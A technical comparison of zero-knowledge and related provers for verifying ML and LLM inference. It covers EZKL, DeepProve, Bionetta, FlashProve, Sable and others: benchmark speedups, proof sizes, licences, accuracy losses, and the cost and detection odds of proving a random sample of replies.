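EZKL's advantage over RISC Zero ranges here from 171 to 1,443 times, far above the published average. RISC Zero took the same time and memory for the linear regression and the tree ensemble, which suggests that both models required only a fixed minimum of each. For models this small, the ratio mostly reflects that minimum and is a poor guide to how the tools would compare on a larger network.

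The number formats also differed. RISC Zero received 64-bit floating-point inputs, while EZKL and Orion used integers with a scale of 1/16. Floating-point arithmetic is slow on a processor that has only integer instructions, so an integer version of the program would probably have narrowed the gap.

Orion's full proving time may be longer than the benchmark indicates. EZKL describes timing the model's execution in Cairo as a way of determining the proving time, but execution only produces the witness.

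### Lagrange Labs against EZKL

Lagrange Labs' claims come from its own 2025 tests. The timings below come from *Verifiable On-Chain AI with zkML and Cryptographic Proofs* by the software engineer Dora Noda, who gives no hardware or software versions.

| Claim for DeepProve | Model | DeepProve | EZKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 158 times faster proving | Image model, 264,000 parameters | 1.24 s | 196 s |
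| 54 times faster proving | Dense network, 4 million parameters | 2.3 s | 126.8 s |
| 521 times faster verification | Image model, 264,000 parameters | About 0.6 s | Over 5 minutes |
| 671 times faster verification | Dense network | Not given | Not given |

In May 2025, Lagrange Labs also claimed up to 1,000 times faster proving and 1,150 times faster setup than "the baseline", without naming the baseline, the model or the hardware. In its documentation, the company instead makes the comparison with "leading competitors" and says DeepProve's advantage increases with model size. The two pairs of proving times don't support this, since DeepProve's speedup is smaller for the larger model, although the models also differ in type.

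The claims about verification speed warrant more caution. Noda writes that the multiples of 521 and 671 compare DeepProve with rerunning the model, but the first appears to compare it with EZKL, since 521 times 0.6 seconds is 313 seconds, or about the five minutes given for EZKL. Five minutes is also very long for verifying a Halo2 proof. Zakharov and colleagues measured 5.4 seconds for EZKL on a two-million-parameter network and 41 seconds on MobileNetV2. Perhaps Lagrange Labs' test included loading or generating keys, or used an unusually slow configuration.

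Lagrange Labs has since repeated the old multiples, which come from small networks, next to claims about much larger models. In its September 2025 announcement of a Gemma 3 proof, the company wrote that DeepProve "maintains" its 158-fold advantage. In June 2026, it placed the 671-fold verification claim beside its claim about language models. *Optimising AI Verifiability with zkML Proofs* (Hishon-Rezaizadeh, 2025), the announcement of a talk by the company's chief executive, also claims a 158-fold advantage over "current solutions", although the comparison was with EZKL alone.

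The proving claim itself is plausible. Bionetta is a rival product, so its makers have little reason to favour DeepProve, yet Zakharov and colleagues confirm that DeepProve proves faster than EZKL. They also tested several tools on one server with an older 16-thread Xeon processor and 350 GB of memory. Their results for zkCNN, which uses a method similar to DeepProve's, are a useful check:

| Model | EZKL | zkml | zkCNN | Bionetta |
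|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network, 2 million parameters | 1,310 s | 1,100 s | 3.45 s | 3.05 s |
| LeNet5 (small image model) | 535 s | 185 s | 1.05 s | 3.75 s |
| VGG11-mini (image model) | 2,650 s | 1,580 s | 4.10 s | 7.70 s |

zkCNN was 380 to 646 times faster than EZKL. Against that, 158 looks unremarkable, and even a four-digit ratio might be possible on a suitable model.

EZKL is also a fairly weak baseline. In the same tests, zkml, another compiler for Halo2, beat it on every model and was almost 13 times faster on MobileNetV2. *ZKTorch* (2025) leaves EZKL out of its comparison for this reason, noting that EZKL takes 966 seconds for a language model with only a million parameters. Some of DeepProve's advantage over EZKL therefore comes from the weakness of EZKL's compiler rather than from a limitation of circuits in general.

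EZKL's speed also varies greatly between tests. Lagrange Labs reports a proving time of 127 seconds for a network with four million parameters, while Zakharov and colleagues needed ten times as long for a network half that size. Their server was old, but settings and software versions probably matter too. On this evidence, Lagrange Labs did not pick an especially slow result for EZKL.

### What a single multiplier leaves out

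EZKL's proofs are smaller than DeepProve's in most of these tests. Zakharov and colleagues report that Bionetta's 0.88 kB proof is up to 4,200 times smaller than DeepProve's, which implies about 3.7 MB for DeepProve. EZKL's proof for the dense network was 127 kB. For GPT-2 with 512 tokens, Gailly and colleagues report a 10.7 MiB DeepProve proof. But EZKL's proofs can also be large. Akor and colleagues got 39 MB for a single normalisation layer, and *NanoZK* (2026) reports more than 14 MB for a language-model layer of width 512.

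Proof size matters most when a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, has to check the proof. Ethereum charges for every byte sent to a contract and every step the contract executes. Zakharov and colleagues consider proofs under 10 kB reasonable for this purpose and rate both EZKL and DeepProve as poor choices. EZKL can generate a verifier contract automatically, but Akor and colleagues found that the contract compiler failed on complex circuits. A multi-megabyte proof would first need a second, smaller proof showing that the first had been checked, and making the second proof takes more time.

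Setup time matters to an operator who changes the model often, because EZKL needs new keys for each circuit. Bionetta moves even more of its work into setup by writing the weights into the circuit as constants, so proving matrix products takes almost no computation. The example layer shrinks from about 200,000 gates to 3,700 constraints. *Benchmarking Bionetta, the client-side zkML framework* reports an earlier test in which Bionetta took up to 2,000 times as long as EZKL to compile.

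The tools also support different models. BrainBench reports that EZKL supports 89% of ONNX operators, Orion 51% and RISC Zero all of them. In 2025 tests by Zakharov and colleagues, DeepProve could not handle ResNet18 or MobileNetV2, two common image models. Benno and colleagues report that the open-source version of DeepProve they examined did not prove reads from a table, such as fetching the vector for a token. Gailly and colleagues list the token-vector step among those that the June 2026 release proves.

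A prover can also gain speed by giving up accuracy. The earlier Bionetta test found that DeepProve was the fastest prover but that its outputs, with the standard 8-bit numbers, rarely matched the original model's. Using more bits made the proofs much larger. The 2026 language-model results use 12 bits, so the 2025 speeds and the 2026 accuracy come from different configurations.

The systems also differ in what they keep secret. According to SourcePulse's *ezkl by zkonduit*, EZKL can keep the data, the model or both private. Bionetta requires public weights, so a company that wants to hide its model can't use it, however fast it is. Jolt Atlas hides the values that sumcheck would otherwise reveal by sending commitments to them, then proves that the hidden values pass the verifier's checks, which is extra work for the prover.

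Inference Labs' *Benchmarks* lists EZKL under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use and modification. Gailly and colleagues released DeepProve under a custom "Lagrange License". According to SourcePulse's *deep-prove by Lagrange-Labs*, an earlier version of the repository applied this licence only to the core proving library and put the rest under Apache 2.0 and MIT, another permissive licence. SourcePulse warns that the custom licence may restrict commercial use or combination with closed-source products. Lagrange Labs calls the release open source, which usually means that anyone may use the code for any purpose, but a business has reason to check the terms before building on DeepProve.

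## Whether proofs are practical for frontier-scale models

In February 2026, proving inference for large models still looked impractical. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than inference and infeasible for large models. Among existing provers, zkLLM had needed over 13 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and DeepProve failed every time Xia and colleagues tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model. If proving a reply took 1,000 times as much computation as generating it, an operator that proved every reply would need 1,000 GPUs making proofs for each GPU serving customers.

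Ordinary servers also run floating-point models, which an integer proof can't match exactly. An operator could make the results repeatable by fixing the hardware, the software and the order of additions, but a prover would still have to account for every rounding step.

### Cheaper checks

Trusted hardware avoids both problems. The chip runs the model in an isolated area and signs a statement of which software it loaded, so the operator can keep its usual number format. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the isolation. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that NVIDIA's white paper on its H100 GPU excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection. That is a serious gap when the customer suspects the operator of cheating, because the operator has physical access to the machine.

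Several providers can run the same request instead of generating a proof, and a referee can settle any disagreement. This works if at least one provider is honest, but every provider needs the model's weights, so it doesn't suit a company that keeps them secret.

Another option is to fingerprint the model's intermediate values. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a type of hash that changes little when the values change little, so rounding differences between two GPUs don't cause a false alarm. The checker needs the weights to recompute the values, so a customer of a closed model would have to rely on an auditor who has them. The tolerance for rounding could also hide a small change to the model.

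A verifier can also check random samples of the computation, which is much better at catching cost-cutting than tampering. The provider commits to every intermediate value, and the verifier picks a few and recomputes each one from the values that feed into it. If a provider skips 4 of a model's 64 layers, about one check in sixteen lands in a skipped layer, and 50 checks detect this with 96% probability. But someone who wants to change one word in the output can run the model honestly and falsify a single late step, which 50 checks among billions of values will almost certainly miss.

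*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms* proposes a way to check inference in services that already hide prompts from the provider, for example by splitting the computation among several servers. One of its protocols handles a pass through the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge prover. Its guarantees are weaker, and when the computation is split, customers usually have to trust the servers not to collude.

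### Three faster provers

The argument about overhead changed considerably between August and November 2026, starting with Attestable, a commercial prover. Its maker reports proving Google's Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens per second on one H100, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. According to noze, the company presents these as alpha figures and gives a context limit of about 16,000 tokens. It does not name the proof system, and as of 12 August it had released nothing that outsiders could run, so they cannot tell what a valid Attestable proof guarantees.

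FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November, has much better documentation. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare, and published the code under the Apache 2.0 licence. It proves inference for Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick at about 110 tokens per second on one H100, and the proofs hide the weights.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve's proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running an 8-bit version of the model in vLLM, a common serving program, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

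Sable, from the company MoonMath.ai, takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B on one RTX PRO 6000 server GPU. At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the proof costs 6.4 cents. Solberg puts the overhead at about 90 times when compared with SGLang, another common serving program, running the model in 8-bit floating point. That is nearly twice the overhead when compared with Sable's own engine. Sable and FlashProve are therefore roughly equal on this measure.

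### Where the speed comes from

FlashProve is fast partly because Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks only a few of a layer's many sub-networks to process each token. Each token uses about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters, and FlashProve's work depends mainly on the number used.

The saving is sometimes smaller. Solberg also tested Sable on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token. Proving 4,096 tokens took 84.7 seconds, compared with 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters. Using about a tenth as many parameters per token reduced the time by less than a third, partly because using fewer experts does not reduce the work on attention or on the weight commitment.

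FlashProve also proves finished replies in batches, so that requests share the work that depends only on the weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists 17 tokens per second for one request at a time and 111 for a batch of 24. A batch of 64 reaches 123 but is unreliable on an 80 GB GPU. Batching adds delay, since a batch of 24 takes almost four minutes and a single request would take about one.

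Both systems fit within the GPU's limited memory by processing the model in pieces. FlashProve keeps the weights in about 290 GB of main memory and loads them a layer at a time. Sable discards each layer's witness after committing to it and recomputes it when needed. This lets it prove 16,384 tokens with 72 GiB of GPU memory, although the full witness would not fit even in the server's main memory.

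Neither system uses elliptic curves. They commit to data by hashing and do most of their arithmetic with small numbers: FlashProve's field is 64 bits wide and Sable's only 31. Sable has to ensure that no sum wraps around in such a small field. Its largest matrix sums add 32,768 products of numbers up to 127, so they can't exceed

127 · 127 · 32,768 ≈ 529 million

which is safely below the field's size of 2.13 billion. Attention over a long text could exceed the limit, so Sable splits those sums into blocks and rounds each block before adding it to the rest.

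Much of the remaining gain came from keeping the GPU busy. A proof needs hundreds of thousands of random challenges, each depending on a hash of what came before. An earlier version of Sable kept stopping while the CPU computed them. Solberg moved this work to the GPU, removed other delays and had the GPU replay a recorded sequence of commands for identical layers. These changes cut the time for the full model from 134 to 101 seconds.

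### What the new proofs leave out

FlashProve's figure of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the text, but the proof does not check most of them as output. By default, each proof covers up to 1,024 tokens and checks only that the next token is the model's most likely choice. A batch of 24 proofs takes about 223 seconds, so FlashProve checks one new token about every 9 seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but its test is looser than requiring each token to be the model's most likely choice.

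FlashProve doesn't check the random sampling that many services use to pick words either, so an operator could choose freely among plausible words. It could also cut a reply short, and the proof would pass as a proof of a shorter reply. Sable checks every generated token, the stopping point and any random choices, which use a seed that depends on a number from the client.

The 1,024-token window is too short for many uses, such as a long document or a coding session. Sable has proved 16,384 tokens, but proving attention takes disproportionately longer on long texts because each token has to be compared with all earlier ones. One sequence of 16,384 tokens took 144 seconds longer than four sequences of 4,096, almost entirely because of attention. Extrapolating from these times suggests that a text of 131,072 tokens would take nearly four hours, almost 90% of it spent on attention. The current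 version runs out of GPU memory well before that, at 32,768 tokens. Ordinary inference also slows down on long texts, so the overhead need not rise, and Sable's fell from 50 at 4,096 tokens to 41 at 16,384.

Commercial services often put a secret prompt before the customer's. A Sable verifier needs the complete text, including any secret prompt, to accept a proof. An operator would therefore have to reveal its prompt to the customer or let an auditor check the proofs instead.

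The integer models also lose some accuracy. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model picks a different most likely token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If mismatches were independent, even at the lower rate a 100-token reply from the 16-bit model would have only about a 0.1% chance of matching the integer model's picks throughout. Anthropic's team did not test how the integer model performs on ordinary tasks.

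Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B predicts text less well than the original, with 8.3% higher perplexity. Ordinary 8-bit floating point raises perplexity by only 0.7%. Solberg traced 37% of the gap to the 8-bit numbers that attention uses to compare tokens. Using 12 bits would close that part of the gap, but Solberg estimates this would increase proving time by 30% at 4,096 tokens and 68% at 16,384.

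Software errors are a further risk. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. A slow second verifier written in Lean gave the same result as the everyday one on every test proof. The prover has no formal check. A bug there could leak the weights or produce proofs that fail, but it can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim.

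As with all of these systems, a valid proof does not show that the operator ran a capable model.

### Comparing the proving rates

One way to compare provers that handle models of different sizes is to multiply the parameters used per token by the tokens proved per second. The DeepProve row uses the best rate that Gailly and colleagues report for Gemma 3, and the Attestable row uses the company's own figure.

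| System and model | Hardware | Parameters per token | Tokens per second | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 | CPU server | 0.27 billion | 1.4 | 0.4 billion |
| zkLLM, 13-billion-parameter model | A100 | 13 billion | 2.6 | 33 billion |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RTX PRO 6000 | 3.3 billion | 48 | 160 billion |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 32.5 billion | 44 | 1.4 trillion |
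| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | H100 | 31 billion | 53 | 1.6 trillion |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 16.2 billion | 110 | 1.8 trillion |

The products for Sable and FlashProve are about 3,700 and 4,600 times DeepProve's. DeepProve ran on a CPU and the other two ran on GPUs, but DeepProve currently does no better on a GPU. Xia and colleagues measured 48 tokens per minute on an A100, which gives a product of only 0.2 billion, while zkLLM reached 33 billion on the same type of GPU. A version of DeepProve designed for GPUs from the start might be far faster, so the gap is better evidence about the current software than about the limits of its method.

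The measure also favours large models, because they spend more of their time on big matrix products. On the same GPU, Sable scores nine times higher with Qwen2.5-32B than with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Gemma 3 is much smaller than either, so some of DeepProve's deficit comes from the choice of model. This effect is far too small to explain a factor of several thousand, but it is large enough that the difference between 1.4 and 1.8 trillion means very little.

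The proofs also establish different things. FlashProve hides the weights, which makes its task harder, but its default proof checks only one token. Sable checks the whole reply but hides nothing. The speed of Attestable's product is in line with both, so it is at least plausible.

AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models. If one used 100 billion parameters per token, FlashProve's figures would imply a proving speed of about 18 tokens per second on each GPU. Ordinary inference would also be slower, so the overhead might stay near 72 times. That is far below earlier estimates, which were in the thousands, but still too high for most services to prove every reply. In a talk described in FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois argued that real-time proofs for frontier models are becoming plausible in the coming years.

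### Proving a random sample of replies

An operator can reduce the cost now by proving only some replies. If it proves one in 1,000 at an overhead of 72, the proofs add 72/1,000, or about 7%, to its GPU costs. Each swapped reply then has a 0.1% chance of selection, and the chance that at least one of 3,000 swapped replies is in the sample is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Proving one reply in 10,000 would add 0.7% overhead, but the operator could swap about 30,000 replies before it had a 95% chance of being caught. If one reply in 1,000 is proved instead, an operator that swaps only 1% of its replies would serve about 300,000 in total before reaching the same chance.

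The operator has to commit to its replies, for example by signing each one as it sends it, before a customer or auditor draws the sample. An operator that knew the selection in advance would run the advertised model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. A missing proof also has to count as a failure, since otherwise the operator could blame a crash whenever the sample included a reply from the cheaper model.

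The calculation assumes that a proof fails whenever the operator has swapped the model. This is nearly true if the proof checks every token of a long reply, but FlashProve checks only one token by default. If the substitute agrees with the committed model on 95.5% of tokens, as an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-32B does with the 16-bit original, checking one token detects the swap only 4.5% of the time. The operator could then swap about 67,000 replies, rather than 3,000, before the risk of being caught reached 95%.

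The 7% also leaves out the overhead of serving an integer model to everyone, which can be much higher. Solberg tested 32 simultaneous requests, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply. Sable's engine produced 213 tokens per second, while SGLang produced 366 using 8-bit floating point, so Sable's engine needed 72% more GPU time for the same work. Three quarters of the extra time was spent processing the prompts, where Sable's software is less mature, and better software could probably recover much of it. Sable's engine was 9% faster than SGLang running the 16-bit model, partly because the larger weights left SGLang too little memory to handle all 32 requests at once.

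Sampling suits some of the uses Anthropic has in mind. A regulator that wants to know whether a data centre serves only approved models is interested in most requests, and can pool the evidence from many customers. Sampling does little for a customer who sends 100 requests, because even if the operator swaps every reply, the chance of catching it is under 10%. An attacker who changes a single reply goes undetected 99.9% of the time. A customer who depends on a particular reply would do better to ask for a proof of it, which would cost a few cents at Sable's current price.
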